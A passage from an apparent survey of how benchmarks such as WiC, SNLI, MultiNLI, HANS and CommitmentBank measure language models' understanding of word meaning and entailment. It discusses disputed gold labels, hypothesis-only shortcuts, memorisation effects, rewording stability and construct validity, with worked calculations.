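Five of the six models did about as well as expected or better. The smallest Mistral fell far short, but it recovered almost completely when it was given one sentence at a time. For the other models, comparing the two meanings seems to add little difficulty once they have the list of meanings. Without a list, they also have to decide how different two uses must be to count as different meanings, and most get this wrong in the same direction.

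### The lean towards "different"

On the coarse pairs, the models answered "different" too often with every prompt. The table shows how many pairs of each kind the six models labelled correctly on average.

| Prompt | "Same" pairs found | "Different" pairs found | Share of "different" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list, label only | 55.8 | 94.0 | 69.1 |
| List, label only | 62.8 | 94.3 | 65.7 |
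| No list, explanation first | 66.4 | 93.5 | 63.6 |
| List and explanation | 73.8 | 95.4 | 60.8 |

The models found nearly all the "different" pairs whatever the prompt, so the list and the explanation helped almost entirely on "same" pairs. Without the list or the explanation, the models missed 44% of the "same" pairs.

The accuracy and macro-F1 for the first row follow from its two recalls. Take 1,000 "same" pairs and 1,000 "different" pairs. The models label 558 of the first group correctly and call the other 442 "different". They label 940 of the second group correctly and call the other 60 "same". This gives:

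- accuracy = (558 + 940) / 2,000 = 74.9%
- F1 for "same" = 2 × 558 / (618 + 1,000) = 0.690
- F1 for "different" = 2 × 940 / (1,382 + 1,000) = 0.789
- macro-F1 = (0.690 + 0.789) / 2 = 0.74

The macro-F1 is approximate because it was calculated from the six models' average recalls, which gives a slightly different result from averaging their six F1 scores. It is also very close to the accuracy, and neither figure shows the models' lean toward answering "different". The precision of each answer is more useful to someone relying on these models. When they answered "same", they were right 90% of the time (558 of 618), but when they answered "different", they were right only 68% of the time (940 of 1,382).

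Signal detection theory, a standard model in the study of perception, gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy the models lose because of the lean. It assumes that a judge forms an impression of how similar two things are and answers "same" when that impression exceeds a cut-off. The calculation here also assumes that the impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for "same" pairs and one for "different" pairs. Recalls of 55.8% and 94.0% put the centres of the curves 1.70 standard deviations apart. With the cut-off halfway between them, accuracy would be about 80%. On these assumptions, the lean accounts for about 5 of the 25 points that the models lose, and a better cut-off would not recover the other 20.

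The noun "club" shows how the lean towards "different" arises. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, one sentence is about a social or sports club and the other is about a club as a body that makes decisions. The dataset counts both as an organised group, so the gold label is "same", but the model treated them as two meanings. "Club" was among the hardest words for every model, and even the large Llama got only 72.9% of the "club" pairs right with the list and an explanation.

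People made the opposite error, calling different senses the same, on the close senses that Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados removed from the original WiC. GPT-4o's lean towards "different" was weaker in Hayashi's test, and some prompt wordings reversed it, so the lean depends on the prompt as well as the model.

### When people re-marked the errors

Zhou and colleagues then checked whether the answers marked wrong were actually wrong. They drew 120 errors on the coarse pairs and 140 on the fine pairs, all from prompts that asked for an explanation. An annotator labelled each pair without seeing the model's answer, then read the model's explanation and decided whether the model was right, had misread the word in at least one sentence, or had understood both uses but chosen the wrong label.

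| Judgment | Coarse pairs | Fine pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The model was right | 39 | 76 |
| It misread the word | 54 | 19 |
| It understood both uses but chose the wrong label | 21 | 33 |
| Other or undecided | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 120 | 140 |

The annotators agreed with the model on a third of the coarse errors and more than half of the fine ones. Each share could be off by about 8 points in either direction through chance alone. The annotators also marked 32 coarse and 31 fine cases in which the model had divided meanings too finely. They found 14 fine cases, and no coarse ones, in which it had merged meanings that should be separate.

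The two sets therefore measure different things. The most common error on the coarse pairs was misreading the word, so a low score on them is evidence that a model misunderstands words in context. Only about one error in seven on the fine pairs was a misreading, and a model can lose many points on them because it separates word senses differently from WordNet.

If these shares held for all the errors, and the overturned errors counted as correct, mean accuracy with an explanation would be 85–87% on the fine pairs and 85–90% on the coarse ones. Most of the gap between the two sets would disappear. But these figures are upper limits, for two reasons.

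The first is how the annotators worked. Zhou and colleagues report that two people judged only 40 of the items in each set and one person judged each of the rest, though their totals of 186 and 188 judgments imply somewhat more overlap. Every annotator had read the model's reasoning before deciding whether the model was right, and a fluent explanation can persuade a reader to accept an answer they would otherwise reject. Labelling the pair before reading the reasoning gives some protection, but annotators could still side with the model afterwards.

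The second reason is that the annotators saw only answers that disagreed with the gold label, so re-marking could only raise the score. Some answers that matched the gold label must also be doubtful, especially on the fine pairs, where people often disagree with the dictionary. A corrected accuracy would require the same check on a random sample of answers marked correct, preferably by annotators who had not seen the explanations.

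## Can a system score well without doing the task?

Shortcuts can make a model's score too high, just as disputed gold labels can make it too low. A shortcut is a feature of the data that lets a system predict the gold label without the ability the test should measure. For example, if most statements containing "always" in a true-or-false quiz are false, a pupil can do fairly well just by looking for that word.

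The standard check for a shortcut is to hide part of the input that the task needs, train a system on the rest, and see whether it beats guessing. An entailment label describes how a hypothesis relates to a premise, so a system that never sees the premise should do no better than the majority-class baseline. If it does better, the hypothesis alone must contain clues to the label.

### Entailment without the premise

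Two teams published this check in 2018. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues used fastText, a simple program that classifies texts by the words and word pairs they contain. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues trained a neural network on ten datasets. Both systems were given only the hypotheses, in both training and testing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

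| Dataset | Always the most frequent label | fastText | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |

The clues come from the crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses to fit a given label. To contradict a caption about an activity, many workers wrote that the person was asleep. Among the SNLI hypotheses that Poliak and colleagues counted, 88% of those with the word "sleeping" and all 52 with "Nobody" were contradictions. For a neutral hypothesis, workers often added a detail that the caption left open, so words like "tall", "sad" and "because" point to that label. For an entailed one, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Length is also a clue, since about half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

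SNLI's instructions may have encouraged these habits. They gave workers the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" with three sample hypotheses: there are animals outdoors, some puppies are running to catch a stick, and the pets are sitting on a couch. "Outdoors" and "animal" were later among the words most typical of entailment.

Across the ten datasets, the neural network clearly beat the majority baseline on six, for different reasons. In one dataset, a program made the hypotheses by swapping words, and bad swaps produced ungrammatical sentences. Of 50 hypotheses that the network correctly labelled "not entailed", 20% were grammatical, compared with 88% of 50 that it correctly labelled "entailed". Another dataset tests whether someone or something in a sentence was sentient, aware and so on. The network scored 86.6% on it, six points above the best published system that saw the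 premises. It could learn that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Poliak and colleagues regard such knowledge as a legitimate part of understanding language, but using it does not involve inferring anything from a premise.

Neither study included CommitmentBank or the RTE sets, so these figures do not apply to SuperGLUE. A dataset can also contain shortcuts even if a classifier that sees only one sentence fails to beat the baseline. On SICK, a set of about 10,000 sentence pairs, the network did exactly as well as the majority baseline. But according to Gururangan and colleagues, Alice Lai and Julia Hockenmaier found in 2014 that negation and word overlap between the two sentences were highly predictive of SICK's labels. The network could not measure overlap because it saw only one sentence from each pair.

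### Does a model that could use a shortcut use it?

A high score with the premise hidden shows that a shortcut exists, but not that a system given both sentences relies on it. To investigate this, Gururangan and colleagues split the test items into "Easy" ones, which a fastText classifier had labelled correctly without the premise, and "Hard" ones, which it had got wrong. They tested three strong systems of the time on each part. The best, DIIN, scored 93.4% on SNLI's Easy items and 72.7% on the Hard ones.

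Gururangan and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that such systems rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis and owe most of their success to the Easy items. Easy items make up 67% of the SNLI test and produced about 72% of DIIN's right answers, only slightly more than their share. A system that used only fastText's clues would have scored zero on the Hard items, so DIIN must have used the premise a great deal. Its lower score on these items may mean that clues in the hypothesis misled it, but Hard items probably also include more ambiguous sentences and wrong labels.

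A better test of use is to write items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, did this with a dataset called HANS. They suspected that systems trained on MultiNLI had learned three rules about overlap between the two sentences:

| Rule: a premise entails... | Premise | Hypothesis the rule wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
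| any unbroken stretch of its words (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| any complete grammatical unit within it (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

The rules work well on MultiNLI. Its training data has 2,158 examples that fit the lexical overlap rule and only 261 that go against it. For HANS, McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 examples from sentence templates, half of them entailments. They then tested BERT after fine-tuning it on MultiNLI, where it got 84% right. On HANS it got these percentages right:

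| Rule | Rule gives the right answer | Rule gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95 | 16 |
| Subsequence | 99 | 4 |
| Constituent | 98 | 16 |

The separate columns show that BERT answered "entailment" to nearly everything, so its 55% average over the six groups reflects very little guessing. It was never right when the hypothesis merely swapped who did what to whom, as in "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors".

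People also found HANS harder than MultiNLI. Crowdworkers got 76% right, and three linguists got 97%. But the crowdworkers did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), so the overlap rules do not explain their mistakes.

When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to BERT's training data, increasing its size by about 8%, BERT got practically all of HANS right. Its MultiNLI accuracy rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%, so the two versions could not have been told apart by their MultiNLI scores. The improvement carried over only partly to other sentences. On comparisons with reordered words from another dataset, accuracy on non-entailments rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

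The HANS results cover BERT and three older systems from 2016 and 2017. BERT's errors show that a model can reach 84% on MultiNLI while almost ignoring word order in some kinds of sentence. They do not show how often the shortcut would mislead BERT in use, because HANS's template sentences are rare in ordinary text.

### When a language model writes the items

Researchers now often have language models write test items, which is cheaper than paying crowdworkers but does not remove the clues. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave three models the instructions that SNLI's workers had received and a third of SNLI's training premises. They trained BERT on each model's hypotheses without the premises and checked the labels by hand.

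| Writer of the hypotheses | Accuracy without the premise | Labels the researchers agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (SNLI) | 72 | 92.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 86 | 83.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 91 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4 | 96 | 94.3 |

GPT-4's items had the most accurate labels and were also the easiest to answer without reading the premise. Its hypotheses were repetitive, and more than 10,000 of its contradictions, over a fifth, contain the phrase "swimming in a pool". For a premise about two women hiking in the wilderness, it wrote that two women were swimming in a pool. The clues in its hypotheses also resembled those in the crowdworkers'. A classifier trained only on SNLI's human-written hypotheses labeled 88% of GPT-4's correctly, compared with 72% of SNLI's own.

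Newer models may write more varied sentences, especially if a prompt asks for variety, and a team can filter the results. But checking that the labels are correct would not have found this problem. The hypothesis-only check takes little work, and it applies equally to items that people and models write.

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that a model given only the hypotheses in SNLI is most confident about contradictions, for which its strongest clues are the words "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". The paper's method gives less weight in training to examples that such a model can already answer, which raised accuracy on SNLI by 0.2 points. That result is little evidence of whether the trained model still uses these clues, because SNLI's test items contain them too. A set like HANS would be a more informative test.

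### Word-in-context with the word or the context hidden

A word-in-context item needs both the shared word and the text around it, so a researcher can hide either. Liu, McCarthy and Korhonen (2021), in *Measuring Context-Word Biases in Lexical Semantic Datasets*, fine-tuned BERT on several datasets in four versions. One version had the full text, one had a blank in place of the word, one had only the word, and one had no text at all. They measured how much of the benefit of the full text remained when they hid a part:

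bias = (score with a part hidden − score with no text) / (score with full text − score with no text)

A value of 1 means BERT did as well without the hidden part as with it, and a value of 0 means the visible part alone did not help. The values below are averages over three training runs, measured on development data.

| Dataset | Only the context visible | Only the word visible |
|---|---|---|
| Original WiC | 1.06 | 0.47 |
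| 2021 competition dataset, English | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Word sense disambiguation | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| AM²iCo, English and Chinese | 0.77 | 0.67 |

On the original WiC, BERT did slightly better when it could not see the word whose meaning it had to judge. The AM²iCo dataset, which pairs an English sentence with one in another language, was less skewed toward context. It includes items meant to defeat systems that use only the context.

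A system trained on labelled WiC pairs can learn that a particular word usually comes with a particular label, even though the word alone should be no help because both sides of an item contain it. In the German part of XL-WiC, a word has the same label in 87% of its items on average, and BERT kept 90% of its benefit when given only the word.

Liu and colleagues also gave people the reduced items. On the original WiC, people who saw only the context got 61% right, against BERT's 65%. With so few human answers, the difference could be chance. The results for AM²iCo, in percent correct, show a clearer contrast:

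| | Only the context | Only the word | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 69.0 | 68.5 | 87.9 |
| BERT | 66.0 | 61.0 | 71.0 |

People and BERT did similarly well from the context alone, but adding the word raised people's scores by 19 points and BERT's by only 5. BERT was therefore poor at combining the word with its context, which is the ability the test should measure.

One WiC item pairs "Google represents a new breed of entrepreneurs" with "The breed of tulip", and the gold label is "different". With the word hidden, an annotator guessed "type", which fits both gaps, and reasonably answered "same". BERT answered "different" whether it was given "breed", a blank, or "type". Liu and colleagues tried such replacements on 11 items where the new word should have changed the answer, and BERT's answer did not change on seven. This is direct evidence that BERT used the shortcut, but 11 hand-picked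 items cannot show how often it did so.

Hiding a word from BERT also removes less information than hiding it from a person. BERT was trained largely by guessing blanked-out words, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such models may be better at using partial input. If BERT could often work out the missing word, part of its success with a blank came from using meaning, but that would not explain why it ignored a word that contradicted its guess.

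### "I don't think" in CommitmentBank

Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues read CommitmentBank items and noticed that the label is mostly "entailment" when the hypothesis appears word for word in the premise. It is mostly "contradiction" when the premise negates the same words, typically with "don't think". For example, one speaker says "I don't think they should abolish it", and the hypothesis "they should abolish it" is labeled "contradiction". They argue that these patterns are easy for systems to learn but confuse people.

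They give examples but no count. The pattern is also part of what the test measures, since a system that has learned what "I don't think" usually implies has learned something about English. Negation alone is not a reliable clue either. In another of their examples, a speaker says of a kitten owner's pet, "she doesn't know that this is a cat yet", and the label for "this is a cat" is "entailment". A system that associated every negation with "contradiction" would get that item wrong. To get both this item and the "I don't think" items right, a system has to treat "know" and "think" differently, as a competent reader does.

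New test items could use "I don't think" in sentences where the speaker accepts the clause that follows, such as "I don't think they should abolish it, I'm certain they should". A system that only matches phrases would wrongly answer "contradiction". Until someone tests systems on enough sentences of this kind, a high CommitmentBank score could come from either understanding or phrase matching.

### Items and facts that a model has already seen

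Systems pick up most of the clues described so far from a dataset's labelled training items. A prompted model gets little or no such training, so it has less chance to learn that "sleeping" suggests a contradiction. But large language models learn from enormous amounts of text, which may include the test items or the facts they mention.

WiC is vulnerable to the first problem even though SuperGLUE keeps its test labels private. WiC's sentences come from public dictionaries, and Hauer and Kondrak found many of the answers by looking them up in WordNet. A model that had memorised WordNet's example sentences and their senses could answer those questions without having seen any WiC labels. Outsiders usually cannot check whether a model has memorised them, because many developers do not publish their training text.

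Researchers can test for memorisation by comparing a system's scores on old and new items. A much lower score on the new items suggests memorisation but does not prove it, since the new items may be harder or may lack a shortcut present in the old ones. The results on Vázquez Abuín and Garcia's newly written WiC pairs were ambiguous in this way.

Changing the names in an entailment item comes closer to isolating the effect of memory. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) took pairs such as "India exports tons of rice" and "India exports rice" and replaced the names with others of the same type, such as Helsinki and Granny Smith apples. The inference stays the same, but the new sentence is unlikely to be in the model's training data. With well-known replacement names, the share of entailments that GPT-3.5 identified fell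 from 92.3% to 55.3%. The share fell from 68.4% to 53.7% for Meta's LLaMA and from 76.2% to 52.4% for Google's PaLM. All three models did somewhat better with obscure names than with well-known ones, perhaps because their training data contained less about the obscure names.

The same study tested whether a model answers "entailment" because it already takes the hypothesis to be true. McKenna and colleagues first asked each model whether the hypothesis on its own was true, false or unknown. They then replaced the verb phrase in the premise with a random one, so that the premise rarely supported the hypothesis. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" does not entail "George Bush is a politician from Texas". The three models wrongly answered "entailment" 1.9 to 2.2 times as often when they had called the hypothesis true. About a tenth of the random premises happened to entail their hypotheses,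 which is too few to explain the difference.

Word frequency had a similar effect. A specific word such as "sprint" entails a more general one such as "run", but not the reverse, and general words tend to be more common. A model can therefore often guess the direction of an entailment by checking whether the hypothesis uses the more common expression. When the premises were random and labels such as "location X" replaced the names, the models wrongly answered "entailment" 1.6 to 2.0 times as often if the hypothesis had the more common wording.

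To measure the effect on scores, McKenna and colleagues split the items by whether the model's judgment of the hypothesis agreed with the gold label. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", and the model has also memorized that Google owns YouTube, so its memory favors the correct label. In the reversed pair, the hypothesis "Google bought YouTube" is still true but doesn't follow from the premise, so memory favors the wrong label. The scores below range from 0 for random guessing to 100 for perfect. Levy/Holt is a set of simple sentence pairs, limited here to those where entailment runs in only one direction.

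| Model | Levy/Holt, memory helps | Levy/Holt, memory misleads | First RTE challenge, memory helps | First RTE challenge, memory misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 62.1 | 37.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 84.6 | 47.5 |
| PaLM 540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 87.1 | 83.4 |

On Levy/Holt, all three models did badly on items where their memory pointed to the wrong answer. The RTE results were more mixed, and PaLM lost less than 4 points. Items like these may also be harder for other reasons. But masking the names in Levy/Holt shrank the gap between these items and those where memory helped. It shrank for every model, from 57 to 18 points for LLaMA and from 74 to 48 for GPT-3.5, so memory of particular people and places caused at least part of the gap. Telling the models to ignore what they knew made little difference.

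These models date from 2022 and 2023, and the size of the effect in today's leading models could be quite different. The underlying cause has not gone away, since current models still learn from the statistics of text. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives a formal account of a related effect, though it does not test entailment. For a cue k and a possible answer t, it takes the model's prior to be the share of k's occurrences in the training text that come with t:

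prior of t given k = (occurrences of k with t) / (occurrences of k with any answer)

A system is likely to make an error when the evidence in the prompt supports one answer but a far more frequent pairing of words in text suggests another. In the SuperGLUE item about Christopher Reeve, for example, the premise doesn't mention an accident, but many texts connect his name with one.

### The same problem in other words

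A model that has understood a problem should give the same answer when the problem is reworded without changing its meaning. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured this with a simple logic problem similar to an entailment task. The prompt lists facts such as "Amy is in front of Bob" in random order and asks a yes-or-no question about two people in the line. They made a second version of each problem by reversing the wording of some facts ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffling the list again. The lines had between 4 and 1,024 people, with 200 pairs of problems at each length.

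For each pair, the model is right on both versions, right on one, or wrong on both. If R, U and D are the shares of these outcomes, then

mean accuracy = R + U/2, and stability = R + D

At 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 got 77.5% of the original problems right, but it solved both versions in only 56.8% of pairs. It solved exactly one version in 32.7% of pairs and neither in 10.5%. Its mean accuracy was thus 73.1% and its stability 67.3%. At 4 people, it solved both versions in 97.0% of pairs.

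A model's overall scores on the original and reworded problems can also be similar even when many of its individual results change. Across all lengths, GPT-5-mini got 70.0% of the originals and 72.0% of the reworded problems right, but it went from right to wrong on 278 pairs and from wrong to right on 314.

Replacing "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right" lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original version from 93.1% to 70.9%, averaged over all lengths. With the new words, it answered "yes" to 78% of the questions, although "yes" was correct for only half.

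Reasoning before answering removed most of the instability. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both versions in 79.2% of pairs without reasoning, 96.0% with a little reasoning, and 99.4% at its high reasoning setting. But when the problems involved 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 at the high setting got 94.0% of the originals right and only 65.0% of the reworded versions. Jiang and Zhai also changed how they presented the problems at that length, so length may not be the only cause of the gap.

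Jiang and Zhai fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on labelled examples of the same kind of problem, with relation words other than "in front of" and "behind". The model got every problem right with the words it was trained on, but on the other two it stayed at 54% to 56%, about where it had started. Rewarding the model for right and consistent answers instead raised its score on those two to 81%.

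Even this test has a shortcut, because its questions always concern the two people at the ends of the line. If Amy is one of them and a single fact puts her in front of somebody, she must be at the front and so ahead of the person at the other end. A model can answer from that fact alone, so a right answer does not show that it worked out the whole order. A wrong answer to one version of a pair is still informative, because either the shortcut or working out the whole order would have given the right answer to both versions.

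## What does a high score show about understanding?

Suppose a model scores 95% on RTE, keeps that score when researchers reword the items, and does no better than guessing when they hide the premise. Shortcuts are then an unlikely explanation, but it is still not obvious what the score shows. The weakest claim is that the model gives the same labels as people. A stronger claim is that it can recognise what follows from a text, which is the ability the test is named after. The strongest is that it understands language.

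If the test items are a random sample from a larger collection, a model that labels 95% of them correctly should label about 95% of the rest correctly too. The score doesn't guarantee similar accuracy outside that collection. BERT, for example, did well on MultiNLI but failed on HANS.

Whether correct labels show that a model can recognize entailment depends on the test's construct validity. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a test measures the concept it claims to measure. An entailment test has construct validity if systems that lack the ability cannot score well and competent readers do not score badly. Tests of the same ability built by other methods should also give similar results. To claim that a model understands language, one also needs an account of what understanding is and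 evidence about many other abilities.

### Taking a test's name at face value

*Towards Fundamental Language Models* shows how much can depend on treating correct labels as evidence of an ability. It investigates whether small models can have a good command of language while leaving facts to outside sources. It takes three kinds of competence from the Council of Europe's framework for language learners and chooses existing benchmarks for each. WiC is the only benchmark for lexical competence, which covers knowing and being able to use a language's words and fixed expressions. RTE, MultiNLI and a set of Quora question pairs are the benchmarks for semantic competence.

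The paper compares 23 models with 135 million to 33 billion parameters. Size explains about half of the variation in the combined language score and over 80% in a score for memorised facts. The memorisation score also rises twice as steeply with size. The researchers conclude that model size is more closely related to memorisation than to language ability.

They may be right, but the choice of tests could produce much of this pattern. Most of the language tests use questions with two possible answers, so a model that knows nothing gets about half of them right, but it would get almost none of the open trivia questions right. A score that starts near 50% has less room to rise. On WiC, disputed labels also limit the top scores, so a model could become much better with words and gain only a few points. No item in WiC requires a system to use a word or know a fixed expression.

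### Does a second test agree?

If two tests of the same ability use different methods and rank models alike, both become more credible. Zubillaga and colleagues make this argument for SemBench, the dictionary-based test they published in March 2026. In English, its ranking of models had a correlation of 0.93 with WiC's, and 0.91 when the models worked from the dictionary's own example sentences. They take the English result as strong evidence that SemBench is valid, but in Basque the correlation was only 0.66.

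The two scores are not fully independent, because both come from definitions that the models wrote and that one small program, EmbeddingGemma, compared. A model would therefore do well on both tests if it wrote tidy dictionary prose or if its wording happened to suit EmbeddingGemma. Zubillaga and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one such program may introduce biases. The models also ranged from 4 to 70 billion parameters, and almost any two language tests would rank most of the large ones above most of the small ones. Comparing SemBench with plain yes-or-no answers to WiC, among models of similar size, would be a stricter check.

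In SemBench's default version, the model works from an example sentence that it wrote itself, so it can make the task easy by nearly repeating the definition in that sentence. On the hardest English items, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 91.3% with its own sentences and 86.7% with the dictionary's. Zubillaga and colleagues attribute such differences to the richer clues in model-written sentences.

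### Tests made for people

Teachers can test a pupil's grasp of a concept with a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A pupil who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question will expose the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this limit justifies exams, and that nobody has shown that it holds for language models.

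They state the argument formally. Let f be a person's or a model's interpretation of a concept, meaning a rule that sorts every possible example into valid and invalid, and let f* be the correct interpretation. Let H be the set of all interpretations that people have. A keystone is a smallest possible set of questions S for which the following is true:

if f is in H, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

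A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must understand the concept. The same inference works for models if they interpret the concept only in ways that people do. A model that interprets it in some other way can answer every question correctly and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding.

To measure how common it is, they asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly. They misjudged whether an example fitted the concept in a little over a quarter of cases, compared with half for guessing. The paper gives this rate as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate, so that guessing counts as 1. The models also failed 40% of the tasks that involved writing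 an example and 40% of those that involved editing one. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not.

BERT's errors on HANS are an example of this in entailment. Hardly anyone who labelled MultiNLI as well as BERT did would so often confuse who paid whom. A teacher could have inferred from a pupil's high score that the pupil understood such sentences, but the score did not justify that inference about BERT.

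One objection is that Mancoridis and colleagues gave none of these tasks to people. They give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but many students can recite a definition and then misapply it. A correct definition may therefore not be a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer this objection with a simulation in which a model also had to judge several examples correctly to pass. Models that passed this stricter test did only modestly better on further examples.

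Their formal definition is also very strict. One wrong answer means that f differs from f*, so even an expert who slips once would count as misunderstanding. The argument therefore depends on the rates, which varied a lot between models. In another experiment, a model wrote an example or a counterexample of a concept and later had to say which it was in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, and OpenAI's o3-mini in under 2%. But when the models graded their own answers to questions they had made up, o3-mini disagreed with the expected grade more often than GPT-4o, 33% of the time against 23%. The rates for today's leading models could be much lower, but the argument would still apply to any model whose mistakes nobody has compared with people's.

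### Choosing, defining, explaining and using a word

For word meaning, *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* comes close to the kind of evidence that this argument calls for, because its researchers tested the same two models in four ways. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters had to choose a word's definition from WordNet's list, write a definition themselves, explain the word freely, and write three new sentences that use it in the same sense. An expert in word meaning judged everything that the models wrote. These are the percentages of acceptable answers on the largest of the three datasets:

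| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Write a definition | 90.3 | 85.0 |
| Explain the word freely | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Write three new sentences | 93.3 | 92.8 |

When choosing from WordNet's list, GPT-4o had an F1 of 82.3. Llama achieved the paper's best figure, 98% correct explanations, on newly collected news sentences. On sentences from specialised domains, Llama's rate fell to 84% while GPT-4o's stayed at 97%, but these percentages fit a sample of only 37 sentences, so the gap is five sentences.

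The models did better at explaining than at choosing partly because an explanation only has to fit the sentence, without dividing the word's meanings where WordNet does. Explaining is the fairer test of whether a model has understood a word. It is also easier to do well on, since a loose explanation can cover two close senses at once, although the expert could mark vague explanations as borderline and rarely did.

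The results for new sentences matter more, because they show whether a model can use what it has explained. Both models did this over 90% of the time on this dataset, so the drop from explaining to using was much smaller than Mancoridis and colleagues found. Everyday words are probably easier than slant rhymes and game theory, and writing a plausible sentence is close to what a language model learns in training. About a third of the sets of sentences closely copied the pattern of the original, which counts as correct but is weaker evidence that the model can use the word freely. In one of the clear failures, GPT-4o had to use "ringer" in the sense of someone who rings church bells, but wrote about chess grandmasters sitting around a board with "ringers fully immersed" in the game.

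An expert annotator also chose senses for 400 of the WordNet items and got 91.25% right, compared with 82.5% for GPT-4o. A second expert, who didn't know which errors were whose, then sorted them into serious errors and borderline ones, which were mostly caused by WordNet's fine sense distinctions.

| | Right | Borderline errors | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 330 | 45 | 25 |
| Expert annotator | 365 | 33 | 2 |

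If the borderline choices counted as right, GPT-4o would score 93.75% and the annotator 99.5%. Most of the errors by both therefore come from the list of senses. But GPT-4o seriously misread about one word in 16, and the annotator one in 200. For example, in a sentence about a stranger who "started to cross the street", GPT-4o picked the sense of "started" that means jumping in surprise. A single accuracy figure would not show how much the two differ in serious errors, because it also counts the borderline ones.

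### Rare senses

Average scores can also hide failures on a word's rarer senses, because most of its occurrences use one of a few common ones. Navigli, who also co-authored the study just described, surveys the evidence for this in *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?* (2026). Models tend to fall back on the frequent meanings. "Shot", for example, can be an injection, an attempt at a basket or a measure of whisky, but it has a much rarer sense in "The cottage lay within shot of the lighthouse beacon".

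GPT-4o's F1 for choosing a sense falls from 82.3 on ordinary test sentences to 76.8 on sentences from 42 specialised domains, and to 45.6 on a set of especially hard items. The last figure needs some care because the hard set consists of items that all the specialised systems had got wrong, so it probably contains more than its share of doubtful labels. Evidence from translation doesn't depend on WordNet in the same way. Navigli reports a benchmark of ambiguous words for which people had listed good and bad translations. GPT-4 translated the ambiguous word suitably about 70% of the time, and about 60% in some languages, even though it scored high on standard measures of translation quality.

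Navigli also describes an experiment that replaced the ambiguous word with an invented one and kept the original senses as options. GPT-4's accuracy was about 56%, compared with 70% for the real word. So part of its ordinary score comes from learned information about the word itself, such as which senses are common, and part comes from using the sentence. People would probably find the invented words harder too, and the comparison would be more informative if someone had also tested people.

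### When a low score says too little

Construct validity can also fail when a system has the ability being tested but scores badly. One reason to expect this on WiC is that Zhou and colleagues' annotators sided with the models on more than half of the fine-grained errors they checked. A model may draw the line between meanings in a different place from the test's labels, as competent readers often do.

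*In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch, 2026) asked GPT-4o and two Llama models to group a word's uses in ordinary text by meaning, without a list of senses. It then compared the groups with WordNet's senses. No model beat the simple rule of putting all uses of a word into one group, but this result looks worse for the models than it is.

In running text, most words appear mainly in one sense, so the simple rule does very well. A model that divides meanings more finely than WordNet loses marks for distinctions that may be sound. Mosolova and colleagues say that sense inventories have "arbitrary granularity" and that their own dataset keeps this bias. Some of the problems were unrelated to meaning. The Llama models lost track of the task after about 300 sentences, and all three models sometimes refused it or, reasonably, asked for a list of senses.

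The way researchers extract an answer can also hide an ability. Scoring WiC by the similarity of a word's two embeddings assumes that a model gives different meanings dissimilar embeddings. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed words such as "bank" and "mouse" through the layers of three language models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The embeddings of the two uses were furthest apart in the middle layers and moved closer together again in the late ones, even though the models' predictions of the next word differed most at the very end.

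The researchers then copied a late-layer embedding from one sentence into the other, and the predictions changed to match, so these embeddings still encoded the difference in meaning. They kept only word pairs for which the model's predictions clearly differed, which exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Still, a similarity cut-off applied to the last layers could give a low WiC score to a model that treats the two meanings quite differently when it writes.

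### Can a system learn meaning from text alone?

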